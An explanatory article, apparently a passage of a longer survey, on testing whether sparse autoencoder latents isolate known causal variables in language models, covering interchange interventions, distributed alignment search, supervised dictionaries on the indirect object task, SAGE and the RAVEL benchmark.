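# Testing whether sparse autoencoder features isolate known causal variables

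## The question and the methods being compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into simpler parts. It learns a long list of directions, called its dictionary, and rewrites each internal state of the model as a sum of a few of them. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Training uses no labels, so nobody decides in advance what a latent should stand for. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one thing the model represents, such as a country or a grammatical role, so that a person can read or edit the model's states one thing at a time.

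This is hard to check because nobody has a full list of what a language model represents, but researchers know part of that list for a few narrow tasks. A model that completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" must carry some information about the continent of Paris, and an experimenter with labelled examples can find out where that information sits and whether the model uses it. Since 2024, several groups have used variables like this to test SAEs. They check whether the dictionary contains latents that carry the variable, and whether changing those latents changes that variable without changing the others. A score on such a test means little by itself, so the experimenters run other methods on the same task, including some that are simpler than an SAE and some that rely much more on labels.

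### Activations and directions

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most current language models are transformers, in which the layers add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of facts about cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations, looked for its variables only in the residual stream, because whatever the layers contribute at a token has to pass through it. Here, a neuron is one standard dimension of any such vector, whether or not a non-linearity precedes it, as in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods across several tasks.

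Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons are poor candidates for the basic units of a model's representations. The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. A direction can involve many neurons. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by assigning each concept a vector and treating the activation as the sum of the vectors of all the concepts present. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats a familiar piece of evidence for the hypothesis, which is that the difference between the representations of "men" and "women" roughly equals the difference between those of "king" and "queen".

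The linear representation hypothesis has a weak and a strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the weak version as the claim that some features are approximately linear directions, and the strong version as the claim that all or nearly all features are. It treats orthogonality as a further property, because moving along one direction leaves another unchanged only if the two are orthogonal, and in practice they rarely are exactly. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. This limit applies to every experiment in this area.

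### What a sparse autoencoder learns

SAEs rest on a strong version of the hypothesis. It holds that a model has many more features than dimensions, that it packs them in as overlapping directions (superposition), and that only a few are active at any one time. Take an activation h with n numbers and an SAE with m latents, where m is usually many times n. The encoder computes the latents' activation values f, and the decoder turns them back into a reconstruction ĥ:

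f = ReLU(E(h − b) + a)

ĥ = Df + b

E and D are learned matrices, and a and b are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or positive. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, and ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus b. Training minimises the average, over a very large number of activations, of

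‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the latents and drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) holds every decoder direction at length 1. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking f and lengthening the columns of D to match. Newer designs often replace the penalty. A top-k SAE, for instance, keeps a fixed number of the most active latents and sets the rest to zero.

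Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic, the method decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Many of these were easy to interpret, and other groups later trained SAEs on much larger models.

No term in the SAE's training loss depends on whether a latent matches anything the model uses. Makelov and colleagues point out that the true features are unknown, that SAEs are trained in order to find them, and that the training loss is only a substitute for that goal. Larger dictionaries improve reconstruction but introduce other problems. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists feature splitting (one feature splits into several latents), absorption (a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them) and composition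 (separate features merge into one latent) as signs that sparsity and reconstruction alone may not yield natural features.

Artificial data let researchers compare the directions an SAE recovers with the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some directions were much more frequent than others, as seems to be the case in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the top-k design recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were the most frequent ones.

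The other common scores for SAEs may be no more reliable. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions in which they fixed the directions or the encoder at random values, or kept the directions close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a causal editing test built on RAVEL. The last result suggests that a respectable score on a test of known variables does not prove that the SAE has learned the model's own parts, and that such scores need a baseline for comparison.

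### Causal variables and interchange interventions

A causal variable belongs to a simple model of the task, which the experimenter writes down first. For questions about cities, this simple model could have variables for the city's country, continent and language, and a rule that outputs whichever one the prompt asks about. The hypothesis is that the language model computes something that plays the same role as each variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the name "what-then-where" for this strategy of proposing an algorithm and then searching the activations for its variables.

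The standard experiment is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a source input and records the value of some feature. The experimenter then runs the model on a base input, overwrites the feature with the recorded value at the same place in the computation, and lets the rest of the run proceed as usual. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". If the feature carries the continent, the output should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If the base is "People in Paris speak", the output should still be "French" after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the language model gives the answer that the simple model predicts.

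The feature can be a neuron, a direction, or a set of SAE latents. Anything other than a neuron requires a featurizer, which maps activations into a new space and back. A rotation can be inverted exactly, but an SAE's reconstruction ĥ differs from the original activation h. If the experimenter runs the model on from the decoder's output, some of the damage therefore comes from poor reconstruction rather than the choice of latents. Mueller and colleagues deal with this by adding the base input's reconstruction error back after the swap. However, any part of the variable that is in the error then keeps its base value, whatever the experimenter does to the latents.

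### Two variables in two neurons

A small invented case shows why the choice of feature matters. Imagine a model whose activation has only two neurons and which knows two things about a city: c is +1 if the city is in Europe and −1 if it is in Asia, and k is +1 if it is a capital and −1 if it is not. The model stores them along two diagonal directions:

h = c(1, 1)/√2 + k(1, −1)/√2

Paris (c = 1, k = 1) has the activation (√2, 0), and Osaka (c = −1, k = −1) has (−√2, 0). We try to change only the continent, using Paris as the base and Osaka as the source.

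| What the swap replaces | Resulting activation | c | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (−√2, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Second neuron | (√2, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Both neurons | (−√2, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| The coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −√2) | −1 | +1 |

Swapping the first neuron turns Paris into Osaka, and swapping the second changes nothing. Only the swap along the diagonal gives (0, −√2), the activation of a capital in Asia, such as Tokyo. With Tokyo as the source, swapping the first neuron gives (0, 0), which is not the activation of any city, so we may learn little from the model's response about how it normally works. Judging by its title, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) raises a similar worry about learned features.

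*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a tiny network that rotates its two inputs by 20° and then computes their logical "and". The network gives the right answer on every input, but swapping its hidden units does not have the effects that swapping the two logical values should have. Swaps do have those effects once the experimenter undoes the rotation, because the network encodes the variables along rotated directions rather than in individual neurons.

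### Probes, alignment search and masks

The linear probe, the oldest of the supervised methods, is a linear classifier that reads a labelled variable from activations. It computes w·h plus a constant and converts the result into a probability. In the example above, a probe with w = (1, 1) reads the continent perfectly. The weights w serve as an estimate of the concept's direction. Probes can also supply a feature to swap. Huang and colleagues used an adversarial version, in which one part of the training optimizes a subspace (a set of directions) so that removing it makes the attribute as hard as possible to read, while another part trains a classifier to read the attribute from what remains. They used the removed subspace as the feature.

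Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns from the effects of interventions, whereas a probe learns from labeled inputs.

1. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R, which rotates activations without stretching them, and choose a number of dimensions, r.
2. Multiply the base and source activations by R.
3. Replace the first r coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
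4. Multiply by the inverse of R and let the model finish its run.
5. Compare the output with the counterfactual label, the answer that the simple model gives after the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy (the negative log probability of that label).

The language model's own weights never change. In the two-neuron case, r would be 1, and R would learn the 45° rotation from training examples labeled with a new continent and an unchanged capital status. The labels have to include the capital status as well as the continent. The plain DAS loss in Huang and colleagues covers only the change in the target attribute, so they had to add terms for the attributes that should not change, creating a multi-task version of DAS.

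In the original experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Given enough dimensions, DAS found subspaces for the two equality relations with an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. The experimenter chooses the number of dimensions, r. Mueller and colleagues used 16 dimensions for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for a city's attributes, and half of them for the answer token. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns r along with the rotation.

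Binary masking leaves the axes alone and learns which of them to swap. Each dimension of a given feature space gets one trainable number m, and during training the swapped feature is a blend:

f = (1 − σ(m/T)) × f(base) + σ(m/T) × f(source)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature that falls during training. At T = 1, a dimension with m = 0.05 has a mask of about 0.51, which mixes base and source almost evenly. At T = 0.01, the end of the schedule that Mueller and colleagues used, its mask is about 0.99, while the mask for a dimension with m = −0.05 is close to 0. The mask starts soft so that gradient descent can adjust it, and by the end it effectively selects which dimensions to swap and which to leave. The training signal is again the counterfactual label. The feature space can be the neurons, the principal components of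 the activations (the orthogonal directions along which they vary most) or the latents of an SAE.

### Where the labels enter

DAS and a masked SAE may train on the same examples, but DAS uses the labels to build its feature, while an SAE test uses them only to choose among features that already exist. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, chose latents with a binary mask. Huang and colleagues instead trained a sparse linear classifier on the latents and kept those with large enough weights. Their results table lists the SAE as unsupervised, which is true of the dictionary but not of the choice of latents.

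| Method | Candidate features | What the labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector swap | The entire activation | Nothing |
| Masked neurons | Standard dimensions | Choose among the dimensions |
| Masked principal components | Directions of greatest variance | Choose among the directions |
| SAE with a mask or classifier | Latents of a trained dictionary | Choose among the latents |
| Adversarial linear probe | A learned subspace | Build the feature |
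| Supervised dictionary | One direction for each value of each attribute | Build the features |
| DAS | A learned subspace | Build the feature |

The distinction matters because careful selection cannot make up for a dictionary that lacks the right directions. In the two-neuron example, an SAE with four latents could have a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every city then activates exactly one latent, with the value √2, and the reconstruction is perfect. Another dictionary could have directions pointing both ways along the two diagonals. Its reconstruction is also perfect, but every city activates two latents, each with the value 1. The sparsity penalty is about 1.41λ for the first dictionary and 2λ for the second, so the first gives the SAE a lower loss.

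Each latent in that first dictionary is easy to interpret: one fires for European capitals, one for Asian cities that are not capitals, and so on. But no mask over these latents can turn Paris into an Asian capital using Osaka as the source, because the latent for Asian capitals is off in both runs. The swap works with the diagonal dictionary, where two of the latents encode the continent. The example is somewhat unfair, since c and k are always present and SAEs are designed on the assumption that most features are absent most of the time. It does show that an SAE can reach a low loss and have interpretable latents without providing a way to change one variable by itself.

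### Detecting, controlling and isolating

The tests measure different abilities, which papers do not always distinguish. A method detects a variable if it can read the variable's value from the activation. It controls the variable if changing the feature changes the model's output to match the variable's new value. It isolates the variable if that change does not affect the model's other answers. Huang and colleagues score control and isolation separately, as Cause and Iso, and average the two.

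A method can detect a variable without controlling it. If the imaginary model had a third neuron that held a copy of c and that no later layer read, a probe on that neuron would always be right, but swapping the neuron's value would have no effect. A method can also control a variable without isolating it, as the swap of the first neuron from Osaka into Paris showed. Nor does control require interpretation. Makelov and colleagues designed their editing test so that it may pick different latents for each prompt, regardless of what they mean, and they test interpretability separately. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) likewise distinguishes scores that relate latents to labelled attributes from tests that manipulate the latents and look for the intended effect.

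### The scale of comparison

Most of the intervention experiments place the SAE on a scale whose ends are set by other methods. The whole-vector swap is at the bottom. It replaces the entire activation, so it can control a variable well, but it isolates nothing when several variables share the vector. Masked neurons come next and show how well selecting neurons works without a featurizer. An SAE that does no better than this does not justify its added complexity for this purpose, and one that does worse has made the variables harder to separate than they were in the original neurons.

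The upper reference is a supervised method, usually DAS, which the papers call a skyline. Chaudhary and Geiger explain that an SAE could in principle match it. If DAS finds separate subspaces for country and continent, an SAE whose latents spanned those subspaces could do just as well. But DAS is trained on the same measure that the test reports, one variable at a time, while a public SAE has to work for any text the model might read. Even a good SAE would therefore be expected to score below DAS, and scoring below neurons is more damaging. If DAS itself finds almost nothing, the variable may be absent from that layer, or the model may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures. In either case, a low score is weak evidence against the SAE.

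## Supervised dictionaries for a known circuit

DAS finds a separate subspace for each variable, not a whole dictionary. Makelov and colleagues wanted a reference in the same form as an SAE, so they used labels to compute a dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. They ran the same three tests on both kinds of dictionary. They used GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and chose a task for which other researchers had already traced the model's steps.

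In a May 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues found that their SAEs controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. They then tried newer SAE designs and, in the ICLR 2025 version of the paper, described two of them as competitive with the supervised dictionary.

### The indirect object task

In the indirect object identification task, a typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the right next word is "Mary". Each prompt has three attributes. IO is the name that occurs once (Mary), S is the name that occurs twice (John), and Pos is whether IO or S comes first. An experimenter can change any one attribute without changing the other two.

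Makelov and colleagues generated prompts from 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, and tested on a sentence template absent from training. GPT-2 Small gave the right name on about 91% of the test prompts. Their main measure is the logit difference, the log-probability of the IO name minus that of the S name. It averaged about 3.3, a difference at which the right name is about 27 times as probable as the wrong one. The logit difference can show that an intervention has weakened the model's preference even when the answer stays the same.

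In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that together perform the task. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier one, and the match between query and key sets how much that earlier token counts. The head then adds up vectors called values from those tokens, weighted accordingly, and writes the result to the residual stream. In simplified form, the circuit works like this:

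1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. Their outputs carry its identity and its earlier position.
2. S-Inhibition heads move this information to the last token, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Name mover heads at the last token therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

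The circuit also has backup name movers, which can make up for damage to the main ones. Intervening on one head may therefore have little effect, so Makelov and colleagues intervened on whole groups of heads with the same role, which they call cross-sections.

The effect of an edit should depend on the cross-section. The outputs of the name movers carry the IO name, so changing IO there should change the answer. The outputs of the S-Inhibition heads carry S and Pos, so changing Pos there should direct the inhibition at the wrong name, while changing IO should have no effect. Isolation is a meaningful test only where an activation carries several attributes. Many places in the circuit carry both S and Pos, and the queries of one name mover, L10H0, carry all three attributes.

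### One direction for each attribute value

The supervised dictionary rests on the assumption that each activation is roughly the average activation plus one vector for each attribute:

a(p) ≈ ā + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

Here p is the prompt, a(p) is the activation at some head, and ā is the average of a(p) over all prompts. To compute the vector for a value such as IO = John, Makelov and colleagues average the activations for all prompts in which John is the IO name and subtract the overall average:

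u(IO = John) = (average of a(p) over prompts with IO = John) − ā

Subtracting ā from John's average cancels the other attributes. The S names and the two orders occur about as often in the prompts with John as the IO name as in the whole dataset, so they contribute about the same amount to both averages.

This only works if the attributes are statistically independent. Take the imaginary model that stores a city's continent and its capital status as +1 or −1 along two directions. Suppose half the cities in the data are European and half are Asian, and three quarters of the European cities are capitals but a quarter of the Asian cities are. The average European city then has a continent value of 1 and a capital value of 0.5, so the vector for Europe includes a component of 0.5 along the capital direction. Replacing it with the vector for Asia would move Paris from +1 to −1 on the continent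 direction, as intended, but also from +1 to 0 on the capital direction.

For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares. This method chooses all the vectors together to minimise the average of

‖a(p) − ā − u(IO) − u(S) − u(Pos)‖²

In the least-squares solution, each vector is the average of what remains of the activations after subtracting the vectors for the other attributes. In the cities example, the capital attribute's vectors would account for the part of the activation that comes from being a capital, keeping it out of the continent vectors. Least squares also handles redundant attributes better, since their mean vectors would count the same information twice. An irrelevant attribute does little harm with either method. Given enough data, its mean vectors shrink to zero if a linear probe cannot predict the attribute better than always guessing the most common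 value.

These dictionaries are less flexible than an SAE because each vector has a fixed strength, whereas a latent's value can vary. A fixed strength suits this task, since a name is either in the sentence or not. The choice of attributes mattered more. Makelov and colleagues also tried describing each prompt by its first, second and third names, which contain the same information as IO, S and Pos, but that dictionary did not approximate the model's behaviour well. The success of IO, S and Pos is therefore some evidence that the model uses something close to them.

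### Sufficiency and necessity

The first test, sufficiency, measures whether a dictionary's reconstructions contain what the model needs for the task. The experimenters replace every activation a in a cross-section with its reconstruction â and divide the resulting average logit difference by the normal one. A score of 1 means the model does as well as before.

For necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the reconstruction error, added to the average activation: ā + (a − â). If nothing relevant is in the error, the model should do as badly as it does with ā alone, a baseline called mean ablation. The average retains the grammar and other content that all the prompts share, so it removes the names without putting the model in a completely unfamiliar state. With L for the average logit difference, the score is

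1 − |L(error kept) − L(mean ablation)| / |L(normal) − L(mean ablation)|

For example, suppose L is normally 3.3, falls to 0.3 under mean ablation, and is 0.6 when the error is kept. The score is then 1 − 0.3/3.0 = 0.9.

Makelov and colleagues tested task SAEs, trained only on activations from indirect object prompts, and general-text SAEs, trained on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The supervised dictionary did well on both scores with only three vectors per activation. The task SAEs also did well, although Makelov and colleagues had called these SAEs' approximation significantly worse than the supervised one, if not catastrophically bad, in the preprint. The general-text SAEs did worse than the task SAEs, probably because indirect object sentences make up very little of ordinary text. The test doesn't use the attributes to score an SAE, so a mismatch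 between the latents and the chosen attributes cannot explain a low score.

### Changing John to Mary

The second test measures control. Suppose we want to change IO from John to Mary in the prompt "When John and Mike went to the store, Mike gave a drink to". The true intervention replaces the whole cross-section with the one from a source prompt that has Mary in place of John. An edit is an attempt to get the same result using the dictionary. Edit accuracy is the share of edits after which the model predicts the same next token as after the true intervention.

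With the supervised dictionary, the edit is one subtraction and one addition:

a(edited) = a − u(IO = John) + u(IO = Mary)

The vectors for Mike and for the order of the names stay where they are.

An SAE has no latent labelled John, and several of its latents may matter. Makelov and colleagues therefore start with the latents active on the John prompt and those active on the Mary prompt. They make at most k changes, each removing one of John's latents or adding one of Mary's, to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the true Mary activation. Trying every combination would take too long, so they use a greedy search. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), a later extension of these tests, describes the search as trying every pair of one latent to remove and one to add, keeping the pair that gets closest to the target, and repeating until it reaches the limit on changes.

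This search ignores what the latents mean. It uses the true Mary activation, which makes the test easier for SAEs. In a stricter version, the experimenters rank the latents by how well they match "IO is John" or "IO is Mary" and exchange the highest-ranked ones.

Counting changes is not enough, because an SAE could have a separate latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos. It could then make any edit by removing one latent and adding another, but only by replacing the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of latent i is

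weight(i) = (fᵢdᵢ) · (â − b) / ‖â − b‖²

where fᵢ is the latent's value, dᵢ its decoder direction and b the decoder's offset. The weights of all the active latents add up to 1, and the size of an edit is the total weight of the latents it removes.

A made-up example shows how the two measures work together. Makelov and colleagues suspect that their SAEs resemble a scheme in which each latent responds to a small group of names and each name activates several latents. In this example, one latent fires for John and Paul, another fires for John and Anna, and two more each fire for Mary and one other name. One latent represents Mike, and another represents the order of the names. All active latents have the value 1, and their directions are at right angles to each other.

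| Edit | Distance from the Mary activation | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Supervised dictionary: one vector out, one in | 0 | 0.5 |
| SAE with shared name latents: one out, one in | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| The same SAE: two out, two in | 0 | 0.5 |
| SAE with a latent for every combination: one out, one in | 0 | 1 |

The SAE with shared name latents can make the edit cleanly, but it needs twice as many changes. The SAE with a latent for every combination needs only one exchange, but this removes the name Mike and the order of the names along with the old latent, then restores them with the new one.

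### What the edits achieved

According to the preprint by Makelov and colleagues, supervised edits that replaced just one vector with another agreed with the true intervention more than 80% of the time. The exception is S, where the test reveals little about the quality of an edit because the true intervention often leaves the answer unchanged, so the unedited model often agrees with it too.

The task SAEs in the preprint used the original design, with a penalty on total activity. With two, four or six changes, they could edit Pos and, to a small extent, IO. They needed more changes than the supervised dictionary, and their most successful edits removed more weight, but not the entire reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues add in the 2025 version that allowing more changes helped these SAEs only marginally.

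Better designs helped much more. The 2025 version includes top-k SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is. With one latent removed and one added, both came close to the supervised dictionary. The top-k SAEs came closest, and results were better when the search could ignore what the latents meant. However, the conditions were favourable, because Makelov and colleagues trained these SAEs only on indirect object prompts and set the top-k SAEs to three active latents per activation to match the three attributes. Choosing that number deliberately requires knowing the task's variables. Still, the result shows that unsupervised training can find directions almost as useful as the labelled ones, at least when the data contain little else.

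General-text SAEs, which are closer to those researchers use in practice, did much worse. Makelov and colleagues report that these SAEs often needed 32 or more changes before an edit had a clear effect, and sometimes 32 were not enough. The weight removed sometimes approached 1. Most of these SAEs had only 2 to 12 latents active at a time on web text. If the numbers are similar on the task prompts, 32 changes would be enough to exchange every active latent, which is not much different from swapping the whole vector.

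Makelov and colleagues say they did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, because they mainly wanted to find out whether the tests could distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They thought significantly better scores might be possible, and the later results for gated and top-k task SAEs support this. However, the team trained its general-text SAEs for this task only with the original design.

Two smaller experiments in the 2025 version help separate the effects of an SAE's design from those of its training data. In the first, GPT-2 Small has to continue sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1714 to the year 17" with a later year. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs of the original design on this task alone. Exchanging as few as two latents gave the same prediction as the true intervention 90% of the time, compared with 38% without any edit.

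The second experiment used a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The prompts describe a child who loves one kind of animal and one sport, and end with "really loved both", so the next word can be either. Makelov and colleagues counted the animal as correct if the model scored it above the other five animals, and the sport as correct if the model scored it above the other eight sports. When they changed the animal with supervised vectors, the model ranked the new animal first in 73% of cases, close to the 77.1% it reached after the true intervention. Accuracy on the unchanged sport remained high at 82.8%. They then tried top-k SAEs trained on the full collection of stories, with 32 or 64 latents active at a time. Exchanging two to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edits.

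An older design thus worked well with narrow training data, while a newer one fell short with broad data. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the training data, or from the number of active latents that broad data require, but the comparison is not conclusive because the tasks and models also differ.

### Random directions as a control

A search that can choose among many latents for each prompt might find a fairly good edit in almost any dictionary. To check this, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. Training could still adjust when and how strongly each latent was active. These SAEs controlled the model much less well than normal task SAEs, so the learned directions do contribute to control.

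The general-text SAEs look bad against the same control. In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues report that these SAEs performed about as well as task SAEs with random directions. In the 2025 version, they omit this comparison and say only that freezing the directions made performance significantly worse.

The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the two groups of SAEs had different training data. The encoders of the frozen SAEs were trained on thousands of indirect object prompts, while the general-text SAEs were trained on such sentences only where they occurred in web text. A fairer control would freeze an SAE's directions and train the rest of it on general text. Korznikov and colleagues later tried similar restrictions on Gemma-2-2B and found that they made little difference to editing scores. The on-par result is therefore a credible warning about how much control general-text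 SAEs offer on a narrow task, but it does not prove that their directions are no better than random ones.

### Interpretability by F1 score

The third test asks whether the latents correspond to the attributes. For a latent and a possible interpretation, such as "the IO name is Mary", precision is the share of the prompts activating the latent for which the interpretation is true. Recall is the share of the prompts for which the interpretation is true that activate the latent. The F1 score combines them:

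F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent with an F1 score of 0.8 has precision and recall of at least 0.67 each. Low recall keeps the score low, so a latent with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 scores only about 0.04, although it carries some information about the attribute. F1 also doesn't measure how strongly the latent fires.

Makelov and colleagues gave each latent the candidate interpretation with the highest F1 score. The candidates included single attribute values, combinations such as "S is John and comes first", groups of up to ten names, and the gender usually associated with a name. Allowing combinations and groups is reasonable because latents need not match attribute values one to one, but it also gives every latent more chances to match an interpretation.

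The supervised dictionary scores 1 by construction, so they gave it a harder test. They broke down the name movers' attention scores into products between a vector in the query and a vector in the key. Most of these products were close to zero, and most of the others were predicted by the known circuit. One unexpected product was in L10H0, where the IO vectors in the query and key reduced attention to the IO name, so this head inhibits both names and relies on Pos to tell them apart. The vectors are therefore useful for studying how the circuit works as well as for editing it.

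The SAEs did better here than in the editing test. Makelov and colleagues found many latents with F1 scores above 0.8, and these generally matched the heads' known roles. SAEs on duplicate token heads had latents for the repeated name, and SAEs on the name movers' outputs had latents for the IO name. The task SAEs and general-text SAEs had similar kinds of interpretable latents. One general-text latent responded to 23 names, most beginning with E, and on web pages it fired before words beginning with E. Makelov and colleagues present this last observation as anecdotal.

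They also checked whether the interpretable latents affect the output. In the task SAEs, keeping only latents with an F1 score of at least 0.6 preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them destroyed much of it. Choosing which latents to edit by F1 score worked almost as well as choosing them without regard to meaning. In general-text SAEs, however, even editing with the best-matching latents took many changes.

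Many latents in general-text SAEs therefore detect this circuit's variables by firing on the right prompts, but they don't offer a practical way to control those variables. One possible explanation is that latents are shared, as in the made-up example, so each carries only part of a name. Makelov and colleagues also found that, in the queries of L10H0, SAEs mostly missed the S names, whose vectors are slightly smaller than those of the IO names, and split Pos into many latents with no clear meaning.

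### SAGE and larger models

The method of Makelov and colleagues requires a circuit known in advance and a separate SAE for each location in it. Venhoff and colleagues designed SAGE (Scalable Autoencoder Ground-truth Evaluation), a three-step procedure, to remove both requirements.

The first is to find the places that carry each attribute. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimate how much the logit difference would change if the output of one head, as received by a later head, came from the other prompt. Running the model again for each of these connections would be slow, so they use gradients. If e is the signal along a connection and L is the logit difference, the estimated change is

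(e₂ − e₁) · ½(∂L/∂e at prompt 1 + ∂L/∂e at prompt 2)

This gives an estimate for every connection from one forward and one backward pass on each prompt. They average the estimates over 250 pairs and keep the connections with the largest scores, grouping those that raise the logit difference separately from those that lower it. They then check the groups with real mean ablations and drop the ones that have too little effect.

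Next, they use least squares to compute supervised dictionaries at these places. They extend the method of Makelov and colleagues by fitting a strength for each vector on each prompt, which makes the method suitable for attributes that are not simply present or absent.

The third step avoids training an SAE for each head. Each head's output is added to the residual stream, so an SAE trained on the residual stream should contain directions for whatever important information the head writes there. Venhoff and colleagues take the latents that are active in the residual stream, select those whose directions have an above-average dot product with the head's output, and find the combination of those directions that best fits the output. This makes it possible to test public SAEs, but on a task they weren't trained for. If a head's contribution is small compared with the rest of the residual stream,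 an SAE could miss it and still reconstruct the whole quite well. The supervised dictionary doesn't have this problem because it comes directly from the heads' outputs.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, with only ten names, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and over 90% of its edits succeeded in every group of connections. Venhoff and colleagues compared it with two public SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. The larger SAE generally did better, but both fell well short of the supervised dictionary. For S and for the order of the names, even 16 changes did not significantly affect the model's predictions. This agrees with the earlier results for general-text SAEs, although the SAEs and the method for choosing where to intervene were different.

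In one conflicting result, Venhoff and colleagues changed S in the connections that most increase the logit difference, and the model often switched to a general word such as "the". They think these edits weakened the inhibition of the repeated name instead of redirecting it. An automatic search for influential connections can thus select places where the same edit has a different effect than in the hand-studied circuit.

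Venhoff and colleagues tested the other models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, along with GPT-2 Small, on a different task called induction, in which the model has to recognise a repeated pattern of tokens and predict the token that comes next. Most language models can do this, so the same test works for all three. The attributes are the token to predict, the token before it, and their order. Supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 for sufficiency and necessity in all three models, and over 80% of their edits succeeded.

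The SAEs again did worse, but the results for Gemma-2-2B were better than those for the smaller models. In the group of connections where changing the predicted token had the clearest effect, none of the model's predictions matched the target without an edit, but 40–50% did after 16 changes. With two changes, the SAE with 65,000 latents succeeded 25% of the time and the one with 16,000 about 5%. For Pythia-70M, a larger SAE improved with more changes when the experimenters edited the token to predict, but hardly at all for the other attributes. The size comparison is less certain for this model, because Venhoff and colleagues list only an SAE with 32,000 latents in their set-up but report results for one with 128,000.

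In Gemma-2-2B, the larger SAE's advantage was greatest when the search could make only two changes, which suggests that a larger general-text dictionary can contain more usable directions for a variable. But this evidence comes from one attribute of a simple task, and even with 16 changes the SAEs remained well below the supervised dictionary, which exchanged a single vector.

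## Changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others

In the indirect object task, any name can be the one that repeats, so an experimenter can vary each attribute independently. Facts about real entities depend on each other much more. A city's country determines its continent and usually its language, and a language model has to retrieve all three from the city's name. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to test whether a method can locate one such fact and change it without changing the model's other answers about the entity.

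### Entities, prompts and splits

RAVEL covers five types of entity, and each entity has a value for every attribute of its type.

| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
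| Physical object | 563 | Category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

An attribute prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of", leaves the value of an attribute for the model to fill in. An entity prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", mentions an entity without prompting for any of its attributes. Huang and colleagues took the entity prompts from Wikipedia. The base input is always an attribute prompt, because the experimenter needs an answer to check, but the source input can be either kind.

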